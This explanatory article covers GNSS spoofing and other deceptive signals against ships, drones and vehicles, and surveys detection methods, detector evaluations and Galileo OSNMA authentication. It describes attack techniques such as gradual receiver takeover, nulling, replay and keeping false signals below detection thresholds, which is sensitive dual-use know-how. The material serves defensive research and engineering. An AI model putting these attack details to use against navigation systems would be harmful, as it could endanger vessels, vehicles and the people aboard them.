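# Detecting and responding to deceptive signals in autonomous systems

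## How false signals mislead autonomous systems

Autonomous platforms are drones, vehicles, vessels and weapons that sense, decide and move with little or no human control. They act on input from their sensors and radio links, so an adversary who can supply convincing false input can change where they go and what they do. A deceptive signal is any signal, object or message that someone makes to mislead the system or person receiving it. Platforms can send these signals as well as receive them. Research on how to detect them, and on how a platform or its operator should respond to an alarm, combines satellite navigation, cryptography and control engineering with older ideas from military intelligence.

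Some of the clearest experiments concern satellite navigation. A receiver for GPS, Galileo or another global navigation satellite system (GNSS) calculates its position and the time from radio signals broadcast by satellites. Most ships and vehicles use civil GPS signals, which are unencrypted and follow a published format, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate them. Psiaki and Humphreys, in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, describe how researchers did this to a yacht at sea. In one test, the false signals drove the yacht's apparent speed above 900 knots and its apparent altitude to 23 km below sea level, on a course that ran under Italy and later Sicily. The crew easily recognized that the readings were false because the yacht could not exceed 16 knots.

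In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys describe another test, a gradual attack that succeeded. They ran it in June 2013 on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre superyacht whose captain had agreed to the experiment. The ship was about 30 miles off the Italian coast, sailing from Monaco to Rhodes, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013). The false position drifted sideways from the planned track, slowly enough that an ocean current could have explained it. The captain responded as a captain should, steering back towards the track and keeping the displayed position within 200 metres of it. Each correction took the real ship further off course.

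Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the ship's logged data through a detector they had designed. It compared the GPS position with dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point, heading and speed. During the slow stage, it raised no alarm before the ship had left the corridor. In the next stage, when the researchers had deliberately sped up the drift, it caught the attack in time in four of the five test timings they tried. The yacht's speed log was out of order that day, so they had to assume a constant 15 knots, which might explain the miss. However, they also calculated that in a corridor this narrow, a worst-case attack would have, on average, about a nine in ten chance of reaching dangerous error undetected. With several kilometres of room, as on the open ocean, the chance fell close to zero.

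### From sensor to action

The yacht's compass, rudder and engine all worked correctly throughout. On a modern ship, the GPS position goes to an electronic chart and then to a track-keeping system, which compares the position with the planned route and sets a heading. A simpler autopilot holds that heading using the compass. The autopilot doesn't use GPS directly, but its heading comes from a system that does. A false GPS position is therefore enough to send the ship off course, and it makes little difference whether a person or a machine reads the chart.

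*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes a similar chain in self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. Sensor data goes to perception, which works out what is nearby, and localisation, which works out where the platform is. Together these produce the state estimate, a constantly updated description of the platform and its surroundings. Some systems also predict where other objects will go next. A planner then picks a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, braking or thrust. On PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, the lowest-level controllers run about 400 times a second, too fast for a person to check individual readings.

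A false input can enter this chain at several points:

- at a sensor, as counterfeit radio waves or light;
- in the scene itself, as an object that a perfectly healthy camera records faithfully;
- over a data link, as a forged command or a false report from another vehicle.

A false signal can enter an autonomous system more easily than it can change the system's behavior. Most platforms combine readings from several sensors into one estimate, a step called fusion, and Zhang and colleagues stress that a false reading matters only if it survives fusion and changes the vehicle's physical behavior. For example, a false return in a car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, may look like a vehicle ahead. If the camera shows an empty road, fusion may discard the return. If the return lasts for a single frame, the software that tracks objects may drop it. But if it persists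 and appears to move, the prediction stage can extend its path into a collision, and the car brakes hard. The later stages can therefore filter out an error or make it worse. This is a reason for caution about laboratory attacks that fool one component, because they don't show whether a whole vehicle would have done anything dangerous.

### Jamming, spoofing, replay and decoys

Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver gets nothing usable. A drone near a strong transmitter on the GPS frequency, for example, loses its position fix. This can be serious, but the loss is usually obvious, so the drone can switch to its fallback, the sensors or behaviour it uses when it distrusts its normal inputs.

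Spoofing is sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. In the yacht example, the navigation display kept showing a healthy position fix, so nobody aboard had an obvious reason to switch to another means of navigation.

In a replay attack, the adversary records a genuine signal and sends it again, later or elsewhere. Specialists in satellite navigation call this meaconing. If someone records GPS signals in a harbour and rebroadcasts them to a ship offshore, the ship's receiver computes the position of the recording antenna in the harbour instead of the ship's own. As Psiaki and Humphreys point out, the method can work even against encrypted military signals, because the adversary can copy the signal without decrypting it. A replayed signal always arrives later than the original, which causes an error in the receiver's clock, its position or both.

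A decoy is an object or emitter built to resemble a more valuable or more dangerous one. The classic example is an inflatable tank that draws a guided weapon away from a real tank. A more recent example is a cheap drone that imitates an armed one.

Most of these examples show an adversary feeding false signals to a platform, but a platform can also send out false signals about itself. Ships broadcast their position, heading and speed over a radio network called the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which other ships use to avoid collisions. Schneier, in *GPS Spoofing Attacks*, quotes a former US Coast Guard official on oil tankers with a top speed of 15 knots whose AIS reported 60 to 65 knots for an hour at a time. These reports do not prove that the crews were lying, because AIS takes its position from GPS, and a ship that receives false GPS signals will broadcast false positions to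 the ships around it.

Some crews have a motive to spoof their own receivers. Psiaki and Humphreys describe a fishing captain who does this so that the boat's tracker shows it outside restricted waters. The victim is the authority reading the tracker. This attack is much easier to mount than one on someone else's receiver, because the owner can cover the antenna to block the true signals. The defence has to include tamper-resistant hardware, since the person in charge of the receiver wants it to report a false position.

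### Where the idea of counter-deception comes from

Counter-deception means detecting deception and acting so that it fails or turns against the deceiver. The term comes from the study of intelligence and war. The deception scholar Barton Whaley recalled that William R. Harris coined it in 1968 while the two were brainstorming, according to *Cyber Counterdeception*, a 2014 chapter from the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. In *On Countering Strategic Deception* (1973), Harris examined how deception affects the systems that warn a state of attack.

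The CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* summarised Whaley's analysis of surprise in 168 battles between 1914 and 1968 to introduce a presentation prepared by Davis and Grabo of the US National Indications Center. His book *Stratagem* disputes a well-known theory that warnings go unnoticed because noise obscures them. Peake (2007), in *The Intelligence Officer's Bookshelf (December 2007)*, reports Whaley's complaint that this theory gives no way to predict deception, and that his own model uses specific clues that point to it. The difference also matters for machines, because a better filter helps against noise but can still let a well-made forgery through.

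R. V. Jones, a British physicist who worked in wartime intelligence, advised looking for clues to deception by examining an oddity through several independent channels, at both finer and coarser resolution (Stech and Elsässer, 2004, *Midway Revisited*). He also advised checking how much the data vary as well as their average, because fabricated data can have a normal average and still vary too little. Jones also recommended experiments that force the opponent to reveal more. The US Navy ran one before the Battle of Midway in 1942, as Cole Herring recounts in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. To learn whether "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, US forces sent a false report that the island was short of water, and Japanese messages soon mentioned a water shortage at AF.

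Michael Bennett and Edward Waltz brought much of this together in *Counterdeception* (2007). Peake (2007), in *The Intelligence Officer's Bookshelf*, says the book addresses how to be sure a source is valid and what to do when one suspects or detects deception. Armed forces have been slower to take up detection. McPherson (2010), in *Deception Recognition*, found that the passage headed "Detection of Adversary Deception" in the US joint manual on military deception covered only what to do after the deception was discovered.

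Scholars disagree about who has the advantage. According to *Cyber Counterdeception*, Jones and Whaley thought it lay with the analyst trying to uncover a deception, while Scot Macdonald, writing in 2007, thought it lay with deceivers, who gain new tools and channels as technology develops. The yacht tests give some support to both views, since the crude spoof was obvious immediately but the slow one left too few clues for the ship's ordinary instruments to detect it.

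### What a detector can check

A detector can check three things about a signal: whether it looks right, whether its sender can prove its origin, and whether it agrees with everything else known.

Whether a signal looks right depends on its physical features, such as its strength, shape and direction of arrival. Genuine GPS signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its signals from one place. IEEE Spectrum reports that in June 2014 a detector Psiaki built on this principle warned the crew of the White Rose of Drachs of an attack that Humphreys's group had staged. A wealthier adversary can imitate more of these features, but doing so costs more.

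Authentication uses cryptography to show that a message or signal came from the claimed sender unaltered. It is effective against forgery but much weaker against replay, because a recording of a genuine signal contains the same proof of origin as the original. It also requires the sender's cooperation, which may mean changing what satellites broadcast.

A platform can check whether a signal agrees with everything else it knows without the sender's help. It predicts what a sensor should report, using its other sensors and the laws of motion, and compares the prediction with the actual report. Engineers call the difference the residual. A false report that a yacht is moving at 900 knots beneath Sicily produces a very large residual, but a slow false drift that resembles a current produces a small one. More sources help if they are reliable. Bhatti and Humphreys note that matching radar echoes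 to charted coastlines would improve a ship's security considerably, but the two often line up so poorly in normal conditions that many crews do not rely on the comparison.

Each of the three checks can catch some false signals that the others miss. For example, a replayed signal can pass the origin check but fail the agreement check, because its delay makes the clock or the position jump.

### Alarms, faults and adversaries

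A detector measures how suspicious an input is, and its designer sets the threshold at which it raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of deceptive inputs that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a ship's detector that catches every slow drift will also go off whenever a real current pushes the ship sideways.

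An alarm's reliability also depends on the base rate, which is the share of checked inputs that are deceptive. Where deception is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Stech and Elsässer argue that people handle rare deception badly because their habits of reasoning suit common events. In their invented example, analysts detect krypton gas in a country and infer a nuclear weapons programme, but forget to ask how often they would find krypton without one. Companies also use the gas to test pipelines for leaks.

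All four quantities are familiar from decades of work on detecting ordinary equipment faults. Bhatti and Humphreys build on that work but warn that "fraud is different from faults". The grounding of the cruise liner Royal Majesty helps to show why. In June 1995 the cable to its GPS antenna came loose on the way from Bermuda to Boston. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, the crew did not notice, and the ship was 31 km off its track when it ran aground near Nantucket. Shipbuilders and operators responded by making bridge systems show the loss of satellite signals more clearly and by making a second GNSS unit standard.

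Both remedies work against a loose cable because the fault is accidental. It leaves signs that nobody is trying to hide, and it is unlikely to affect two units in the same way at the same moment. Neither remedy does much against a spoofer. The signal never disappears, so there is no loss to display, and both receivers pick up the same false broadcast, so they agree with each other. An adversary can also choose the place and time, perhaps a narrow channel at night, so the record of past failures is a poor guide to the next one. An adversary who knows or guesses the detector's threshold can shape the deception to keep the readings below it, which is called a stealthy attack.

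Staying below the threshold limits the attacker. Psiaki and Humphreys observe that a spoofer must be patient to look physically plausible. The patience required depends on the receiver and the other sensors aboard, since a better compass or motion sensor narrows the range of false movements that would pass as real. A slow attack also takes longer to do harm, which gives other checks more time to catch it.

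## Finding forged satellite-navigation signals in the receiver

The receiver is the first place where a platform can catch a false GPS signal, before the position reaches the chart or the autopilot. The checks it can make depend on how it finds genuine signals, which are weak because navigation satellites are more than 20,000 km away. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts the power arriving at an antenna as low as −160 dBW, a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. This is far below ordinary thermal noise.

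The receiver can find such a weak signal because the signal's pattern is known in advance. Each satellite repeats its own published code, a sequence of ones and zeros. The receiver generates the same code and slides it in time against the noisy incoming signal, measuring at each step how well the two match. Engineers call this correlation. At almost every step the matches and mismatches cancel out. When the two codes line up, the correlation rises to a sharp peak, and the timing of the peak shows how long the signal took to arrive. Multiplying that travel time by the speed of light gives a distance.

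The receiver's clock is never exactly right, and its error shifts every distance by the same amount. Engineers therefore call these distances pseudoranges:

pseudorange = true distance to the satellite + speed of light × clock error

A receiver must solve for its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites (Safi, 2025, *GNSS Timing Spoofing Detection*). With a fifth satellite, it has more equations than unknowns and can test whether all the pseudoranges fit a single position. This is an old check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). It works well when one satellite develops a fault, because the bad range doesn't fit with the others. It also catches a crude spoofer whose false ranges contradict one another.

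Checking whether the pseudoranges agree with one another doesn't catch a spoofer who picks a false position and clock error and calculates the matching pseudorange for every satellite. Those ranges fit together as well as genuine ones do. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, call the result full deception, in which the receiver has no genuine measurements left and settles on a false but internally consistent position. If the spoofer takes over only some of the satellite signals, the true and false ranges usually conflict, and the outcome is hard to predict. The receiver may report a biased position or none at all.

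Phones have accepted false signals even when nobody meant to deceive them. At a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, someone failed to shut down a signal simulator properly. According to Argo and colleagues, many phones within about 10 metres locked on to its signal and showed the wrong date or time.

### The gradual takeover

A spoofer also has to make the receiver follow the false signals while the true ones are still arriving. A crude way is to jam the receiver until it loses the satellites and hope it picks up the stronger false signals when it searches again, but the interruption warns the victim.

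A spoofer can take over a receiver gradually, without making it lose lock. Psiaki and Humphreys describe three stages. The false signals start out faint and aligned with the true ones, so that their correlation peaks coincide. They then grow stronger until the receiver is tracking them. Finally, they drift away from the true signals together, shifting the receiver's computed position or clock. The ranges agree with one another throughout, so receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which looks for inconsistent ranges, does not detect the attack.

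The attack works only if the false signals align precisely with the true ones at the victim's antenna. If the timing is poor, the two interfere with each other and the effect resembles jamming, as Kaasalainen, Honkavaara and colleagues (2026) note in *GNSS security and resilience in Eastern Finland*. Even a well-timed takeover leaves traces. Power in the band rises, two versions of every signal overlap for a while, and the false versions normally all come from one transmitter.

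### Total received power

Satellite signals are so faint that almost all the power in the band is noise, and the total stays nearly constant. The receiver measures this power indirectly through its automatic gain control, a circuit that adjusts amplification to keep the signal at a usable level. When a nearby transmitter adds power, the circuit lowers the gain. Psiaki and Humphreys regard a sudden rise in received power of more than 1 or 2 decibels (roughly 25 to 60%) as a possible sign of attack.

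A jammer also adds power, so spoofing and jamming can't be distinguished by the gain alone. The receiver can also check the carrier-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of each satellite's signal relative to the background noise. Jamming raises the noise, so this ratio falls along with the gain. A spoofer supplies strong imitation satellite signals, so the gain can change while the ratio holds steady. Zeng and colleagues give this as a rule for separating spoofing from jamming.

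The ratio alone is a poor way to detect forged signals. Kaasalainen and colleagues point out that even tree leaves lower it, and that it can drop to zero in a tunnel. Safi examined recordings of attacks on a receiver's clock and found that monitoring the ratio did not reveal the attacks.

A patient attacker can defeat the power check by keeping the false signals only slightly stronger than the true ones, and can reduce the power further after taking over the receiver. The check also has practical limits on cheap devices. Android phones let apps read the gain, but Argo and colleagues warn that the readings behave differently from one model to the next.

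### Distortion of the correlation peak

For a standard GPS signal, the correlation peak is roughly a triangle. As a false signal begins to pull away from the true one, the peak becomes the sum of two overlapping triangles, which may be lopsided or have a shoulder. An ordinary receiver measures the peak at only a few points, enough to stay centred on it. A detector measures more points and raises an alarm when the shape differs too much from the expected one.

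The distortion sometimes appears in the phase of the radio wave rather than in the height of the peak. Two waves that are out of step leave energy in a part of the receiver's output that should contain almost only noise. Psiaki and Humphreys show one instant from a live attack in which the triangular peak looked normal but the phase was clearly wrong. At another instant the reverse could have been true, so a good detector checks both the peak and the phase.

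The main difficulty is multipath. A signal that bounces off a building arrives slightly later than the direct one, which again produces two overlapping peaks in the receiver. Kaasalainen and colleagues consider peak monitoring extremely effective against spoofing, but say it can't distinguish an attack from multipath where reflections are strong. This is a serious limitation for delivery drones and driverless cars, which may spend much of their time among buildings.

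The distortion lasts only while the two peaks overlap. Once they have separated, the receiver is following an undistorted false peak, and a detector that missed the takeover will have no distortion to detect until the next takeover.

### Why power and distortion checks belong together

A false signal much stronger than the true one leaves the peak almost undistorted, but its extra power sets off the power alarm. A weak false signal may not set off the alarm, but the true signal is then strong enough by comparison to distort the peak. An attacker who adjusts the power to avoid one check is therefore more likely to be detected by the other.

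Using both checks also reduces false alarms, because jamming disturbs the power check while severe multipath disturbs the distortion check. Wesson, Evans and Humphreys (2013) found that the combination detects spoofing better than either check alone and has a lower false alarm rate. *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (2017) evaluated a combined detector on 27 recordings. Only six contained spoofing, while fourteen came from places with many reflections, four contained jamming and three were quiet. This mix is sensible because the hard part is often avoiding false alarms when reflections look like an attack.

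Some commercial receivers can already detect forged signals. *Assessment of GPS Spoofing Detection via Radio Power and Signal Quality Monitoring* combines gain, carrier-to-noise ratio and several correlation measurements that such receivers provide without extra hardware.

Two changes can strengthen the pair. The first is to judge all the satellites together, which gave the most promising results in *Hypothesis testing methods to detect spoofing attacks*. This probably helps because a wall affects each satellite's signal differently, while a spoofer has to move all of them in a coordinated way. The second is to limit how fast the receiver's clock and position may plausibly drift. Psiaki and Humphreys argue that this forces the spoofer to separate the peaks slowly, so the distortion lasts longer.

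### Searching for a second copy

After a takeover, the true signals are usually still present, but the receiver no longer tracks them. It can look for them by searching every possible delay and frequency for each satellite's code, and it raises an alarm if it finds the same satellite twice. Unlike the distortion check, this search can work long after the peaks have separated. It may also let the receiver separate the true signals from the false ones and recover its real position.

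The search takes a lot of computation. Psiaki and Humphreys suggest using spare processing capacity to check one satellite at a time, which makes the search practical but slower. A strong echo from a distant surface may also look like a separate copy of the signal. But an echo always arrives later than the direct signal, so it would not explain a second copy that arrives earlier than the tracked one.

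A spoofer can hide the true signals by overpowering them, but the power check should detect this. A more sophisticated attacker can try to cancel each true signal by sending its exact opposite, a technique called nulling. If this works, the receiver has no second copy of the signal to find and no distortion to detect. Nulling requires very precise control of signal strength and phase at the victim's antenna. Humphreys's group studied the difficulties experimentally and judged that they could be overcome, but an article in GPS World reports that nulling was hard to maintain even in a laboratory with nothing moving.

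### Direction of arrival

A receiver with two or more antennas can learn something about a signal's direction by comparing its phase at each antenna. Psiaki and Humphreys say a well-designed receiver can measure phase to about one-fortieth of a cycle, or around 5 mm for a GPS signal with a 19 cm wavelength. With antennas only 10 cm apart, this precision gives a direction to within about 3 degrees.

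A receiver with two antennas can detect a simple spoofer without calculating the direction of every signal. It subtracts the phase at one antenna from the phase at the other, then compares the result between satellites. Genuine signals give different results because the satellites are in different places. If the signals all come from one transmitter, they arrive from the same direction, so the results match except for noise, and the detector raises an alarm. The detector that warned the crew of the White Rose of Drachs used this principle. A receiver with a single antenna can make a similar comparison if the antenna moves in a known way.

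Multipath is less of a problem here than for peak monitoring, because reflections would have to bring every satellite's signal in from the same direction to cause a false alarm. To defeat the check, an attacker has to place several transmitters around the victim so that the directions look plausible. This is expensive and cumbersome, except for someone like the fishing captain who spoofs their own receiver.

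Defenders also face significant difficulties in using antenna arrays. Kaasalainen and colleagues note that the distances and angles between the antennas must be known and the measurements closely synchronised. Phones don't have antenna arrays, and small drones have little room for them, although armed forces already fit them to larger drones. A conventional array also needs more elements than there are separate signals to handle. Zeng and colleagues describe attempts to make arrays more practical, including one with three cheap antennas in a line that reduced the spread of direction errors by 55%.

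### The attack and defence matrix of 2016

In 2016, Psiaki and Humphreys compared 13 kinds of attack with 13 defences and rated the chance of detection for each pair. They ordered both lists by cost, including the expertise and effort required as well as the equipment. The ratings are expert judgements and not measured rates. A selection shows why a combination is worth more than its parts:

| Defence | Simple rebroadcast | Simulator not aligned with true signals | Gradual takeover | Takeover with nulling | Takeover from several transmitters |
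|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing ranges (RAIM) | low | low | low | low | low |
| Power and sudden jumps | medium | high | low | low | low |
| Peak distortion | medium | medium | medium | low | medium |
| Power, jumps, distortion and drift | high | high | high | medium | high |
| Several receiving antennas | high | high | high | high | medium |

Against a gradual takeover, power monitoring rates low and distortion monitoring rates medium, but the two rate high when combined with checks for jumps and drift. Using several antennas works better against nulling, because cancelling the true signals doesn't change the direction the false ones come from. The matrix has no row for the second-copy search. It includes signed navigation messages, which rate high against a basic gradual takeover but low against a simple rebroadcast.

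The two engineers recommended starting with cheap measures that manufacturers could add with minor changes, such as monitoring power, clock drift and sudden jumps. At the time, they knew of no commercial civilian receiver that could resist a state-of-the-art attack, and of no confirmed malicious use of a device that gradually takes over a receiver.

Receivers have improved since then, but unevenly. Kaasalainen and colleagues report that spoofing has increased and that modern receivers are beginning to reject signals that are too strong. Many older receivers still lock on to the strongest signal available. Argo and colleagues think phones have improved little, and found little evidence that they can resist or detect spoofing. They describe one team that first tested three phones, which mostly withstood an attack, possibly because they could still use genuine signals on another frequency and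 nearby mobile or Wi-Fi networks. When the team tested 18 phones under harder conditions, far more of them reported the false position.

### Recorded attacks and field trials

Testing is difficult because broadcasting false satellite signals is illegal in most circumstances and could endanger other users, so researchers often use recordings instead. The best known are the Texas Spoofing Test Battery (TEXBAT), from the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. The collection began with six attack recordings in 2012, and the laboratory added two more in 2015, which Humphreys describes in *TEXBAT Data Sets 7 and 8*.

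TEXBAT contains digitised radio signals that a receiver has not yet processed. The laboratory made the attacks with the most advanced civilian spoofer publicly disclosed at the time. The recordings represent both stationary and moving receivers, and the collection includes matching recordings without an attack. Anyone can play the same attack into different receivers and compare the results. The aim was to give "spoof resistant" a testable meaning. Humphreys (2012) proposed to a US civil GPS committee that a receiver be called spoof resistant if, in every TEXBAT test, it either detects the spoofing or is unaffected by it.

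A good score on these recordings is only limited evidence that a detector works, for two reasons. First, the recordings bypass the antenna, so they can't test whether a detector notices that all the signals come from one direction. Second, the attacks are imperfect. Humphreys, Bhatti and colleagues (2012) themselves pointed out in *The Texas Spoofing Test Battery* that the recordings contain readily detectable anomalies. The article in GPS World makes the same point about attempts to cancel the true signal (nulling), which leave traces of it that make detection too easy and so make the detector look better than it is.

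Field trials supply some of the missing realism. At Jammertest, an annual international event at Andøya in Norway, the organisers broadcast different kinds of jamming and spoofing in a controlled setting. Participants bring their own receivers and antennas, and the trials test the whole system, including the antenna and the effects of the local surroundings. A field trial is harder to repeat exactly than a recording, and participants encounter only the attacks the organisers have planned.

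### Detection rates with their false alarms

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector that always raises an alarm catches every attack. Zeng and colleagues give both figures for several of the methods in their survey:

| What the detector examines | Test | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the correlation peak and power distortion | TEXBAT | 87% | 1% |
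| Energy in the normally quiet part of the signal, compared between satellites | One TEXBAT scenario | 95% | 1% |
| Carrier-to-noise ratio and frequency shift | Drone flights | over 95% | 5% |
| Smoothed carrier-to-noise ratio | False signal 5 dB stronger than the true one | 98% | 10% |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods because the tests differ and the survey mostly uses the term "detection accuracy", which can also count genuine signals that a detector correctly leaves alone. The second method was meant to handle the multipath that still caused problems for the first, but its 95% comes from a single scenario. The drone result is encouraging because it held at different speeds, heights and positions.

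A false alarm rate of 5% is still high for continuous use. If a detector made a separate decision every second, it would raise about 180 false alarms in an hour of normal flight, or 36 at a rate of 1%. Designers can require several suspicious readings in a row before an alarm, but this delays the warning.

### Learned classifiers and hand-built tests

The methods in the table rely mainly on measurements and thresholds that engineers chose. A classifier can instead learn the boundary between genuine and false signals from examples, and it has the advantage of being able to combine many weak clues. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Marata, Sankari and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier whose accuracy rose from 76% with one receiver measurement to 96% with seven.

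Some learned detectors have high reported accuracy. Zeng and colleagues cite one based on decision trees that has 95.25% accuracy and 4.3% false alarms, and needs only 2 milliseconds per decision. Another reached 99.53% accuracy with 1% false alarms using an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct its input and therefore does so poorly when the input is unlike its training data.

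Safi applied a related method, called an isolation forest, to data from Jammertest 2024. It flags measurements that are easy to separate from the rest. It caught every instance of spoofing and raised two false alarms in 4,695 normal samples, or about 0.04%. Simpler tests of range errors and of the receiver's own validity flags also detected the attacks, but with more false alarms. These results come from only one type of receiver at one event and concern attacks on the receiver's clock.

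Classifiers become less reliable in conditions that were absent from their training data. Marata and colleagues describe a neural network that scored more than 99% when the training and test recordings were similar, but 44% on TEXBAT's seventh recording, which it had not trained on. In their own earlier work, accuracy on unfamiliar recordings ranged from 52% to 99.9%. Training on complex attacks helped more than training on simple ones.

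These drops suggest that a classifier can learn the peculiarities of a recording along with the signs of spoofing. Laboratory data may make this worse. Kaasalainen and colleagues warn that laboratory samples used for jamming classifiers can be too "clean" compared with signals under an open sky.

Hand-built tests also depend on assumptions about genuine signals and the attacker, so a test designed for simple spoofing often fails against a complex attack. But some rely on physics that holds everywhere. Genuine signals arrive from satellites in different directions, for example, so a detector can flag signals that all come from the same direction even if it hasn't seen that particular attack before.

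Marata and colleagues trained a network on several kinds of attack so that it could adapt to a new one from a few labelled examples. The network combines the tiny imperfections that each transmitter's hardware leaves in its signal with measurements from later stages of the receiver. Its accuracy was above 95% on recordings from TEXBAT and a similar collection, including the seventh TEXBAT recording.

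However, those labelled examples came from the same recording as the test. The researchers cut a minute of each recording into 4-millisecond slices, so the network could adjust to an attack using some slices before they tested it on others. This approach could help update a fleet after one vehicle has recorded a new kind of spoofing, but the first vehicle to meet it would have no labelled examples to learn from.

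## Cryptographic proof of where a signal came from

A receiver can check a signal's power and direction on its own, but authentication requires the satellite operator to add data to the broadcast that only the holder of a secret key could have produced.

The usual method is a digital signature. The operator keeps a private key secret, lets anyone have the matching public key, and uses the private key to calculate a signature for each message. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature, but they can't use that key to sign a different message. This suits a broadcast to billions of strangers because the receivers hold no secret that an attacker could steal.

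The drawback of signatures is their length. A common type takes 512 bits, and Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, had only 40 spare bits in each two-second page of its message. Even using all the spare bits, a satellite would take 26 seconds to send one signature.

A message authentication code, or tag, can be much shorter than a digital signature. The sender calculates the tag from the message and a secret key, and a receiver with the same key repeats the calculation and compares the results. Galileo's tags have 40 bits, so a random guess has about a one in a trillion chance of being right. However, anyone who has the key to check a tag can also forge one. If every receiver in a public service held the key, a forger could get it by buying a receiver.

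### Releasing the key after the message

A protocol called TESLA solves this problem by delaying the release of the key. The satellite sends the message and its tag first, then later releases the key so that everyone can check the tag. A forger can also use the key by then, but receivers no longer accept new tags made with it.

The receiver still needs proof that the released key belongs to the operator. The operator therefore makes a long chain of keys in advance, using a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. It starts with a random key and hashes it again and again. In simplified form:

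earlier key = hash(later key)

The operator releases the keys in the reverse of the order in which it calculated them. The last key it calculated is the root key, which it signs with a digital signature. When a new key arrives, the receiver hashes it repeatedly until it reaches the root key or another key it has already verified. If it reaches neither, the key is false. One long signature can therefore support many short tags. A receiver that misses some keys, for example in a tunnel, can verify the next one by hashing it a few more times.

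### How Galileo's OSNMA works

Galileo uses this method in its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The service authenticates the navigation message, which contains the satellites' orbits and clock corrections. The receiver must already have some information before it can start:

- the operator's public key, which it can download or collect from the satellites;
- a value called the Merkle tree root, available only by download, which lets it verify future public keys and emergency alerts;
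- an independent source of time, which must be accurate to within five minutes, according to IALA's *Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*.

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) sets out the checks, which work as follows:

1. The receiver uses the public key to verify the signature on the root key.
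2. It stores each navigation message and the tag that goes with it.
3. When the satellites release the key for that tag, it hashes the key back to the root key.
4. It uses the key to calculate its own tag from the stored message. If the two tags match, the message is genuine.

In *Galileo OSNMA*, Fernandez Hernandez (2025) explains that the key normally follows 30 seconds after the tag. A slower type of tag, with a delay of 330 seconds, is meant for receivers with poor clocks, which might otherwise accept a forgery made after the key became public.

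Every 30 seconds, a participating satellite sends 480 bits of tags and keys, plus 120 bits for the service's status and pieces of the signed root key. Only some satellites send this data at any moment, but their tags also cover the other satellites' messages, so a receiver can authenticate satellites that send no tags.

The wait for a first authenticated position depends on what the receiver has stored. The European Union gives these times, which receivers should achieve in 95% of cases:

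| Already stored | Normal tags | Slow tags |
|---|---|---|
| Public key and verified root key | 130 seconds | 460 seconds |
| Public key only | 300 seconds | 520 seconds |
| Neither | up to 6 hours | up to 6 hours |

The six-hour wait occurs because the satellites broadcast the public key only once every six hours. A drone operator can avoid the wait by downloading the key before take-off.

### OSNMA in service

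The satellites began test transmissions in 2021, and the service became operational on 24 July 2025. Trucks and buses were the first large application. Since December 2025, the EU has required all newly registered trucks and buses to have a tachograph that supports OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Tachographs record driving times and journeys, so some users have a reason to falsify the position. Future versions of OSNMA should also authenticate the navigation data that GPS satellites broadcast.

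The European Union's main target is for any place on Earth to receive tags for at least four satellites, the minimum needed for a position, in at least 95% of 30-second intervals over a year. It also aims for OSNMA users to be able to use the same satellites as ordinary users at least 95% of the time. The service met both targets in every month of the first quarter of 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Performance Reports for Q1 2026 are now available!* (2026).

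These figures measure how reliably the satellites supply the proof. They aren't detection rates, and they leave out interference and the receiver's own errors. The European Union also restricts the service to uses where a failure could not injure anyone, unless users add certified systems. This excludes relying on OSNMA alone to steer a driverless car. The EU doesn't certify receivers, so the quality of the checks depends on the manufacturer.

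OSNMA's more basic limitation is that it protects only the message, not the code the receiver times to measure distance. Galileo's open codes are public, so a spoofer can copy a genuine message, with its valid tags, onto a code with false timing. The message then passes every check, but the receiver still computes the wrong position.

OSNMA makes this harder because nobody outside the system can predict the tags and keys, so the spoofer has to receive those bits before imitating them. A receiver that closely examines the start of each unpredictable bit may detect that the imitation is late or that the spoofer guessed. Fernandez-Hernandez (2026) notes in *Beyond OSNMA* that the benefit exists only if the receiver makes this check.

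### Protecting the ranging code itself

Armed forces have long used a stronger method, in which GPS satellites broadcast military signals with encrypted codes. Only a receiver with the secret key can generate the matching code, so a spoofer without the key can't produce the signal from scratch. But the receiver holds the same secret as the satellite, so the armed forces must control every receiver and protect the keys inside. That is impractical for billions of phones and cheap drones.

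Chimera, a proposal from the US Air Force Research Laboratory for a civilian GPS signal, combines a protected code with delayed key release. The satellite would replace small parts of the public code with secret markers. A receiver would record the raw signal, wait for the key, work out where the markers should be and look for them in its recording. Ordinary receivers could keep using the signal with only a small loss of signal strength, because most of the code would be unchanged.

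In Chimera's slow version, the receiver gets the key from the digitally signed navigation message and can complete a check every three minutes. In the fast version, the receiver gets the key through another channel, such as the internet, and a check takes 1.5 or 6 seconds. The laboratory's NTS-3 satellite, launched in August 2025, was built partly to test Chimera. The GPS satellites in regular service do not offer it.

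The markers are much harder to copy than message bits because each element of the code is very short and lies far below the noise. Psiaki and Humphreys say that an adversary trying to read and resend the elements would probably need a better antenna and certainly much more processing. They think this is still possible, because the adversary can get many elements wrong and compensate with a stronger signal, although the receiver's power check could detect the extra power.

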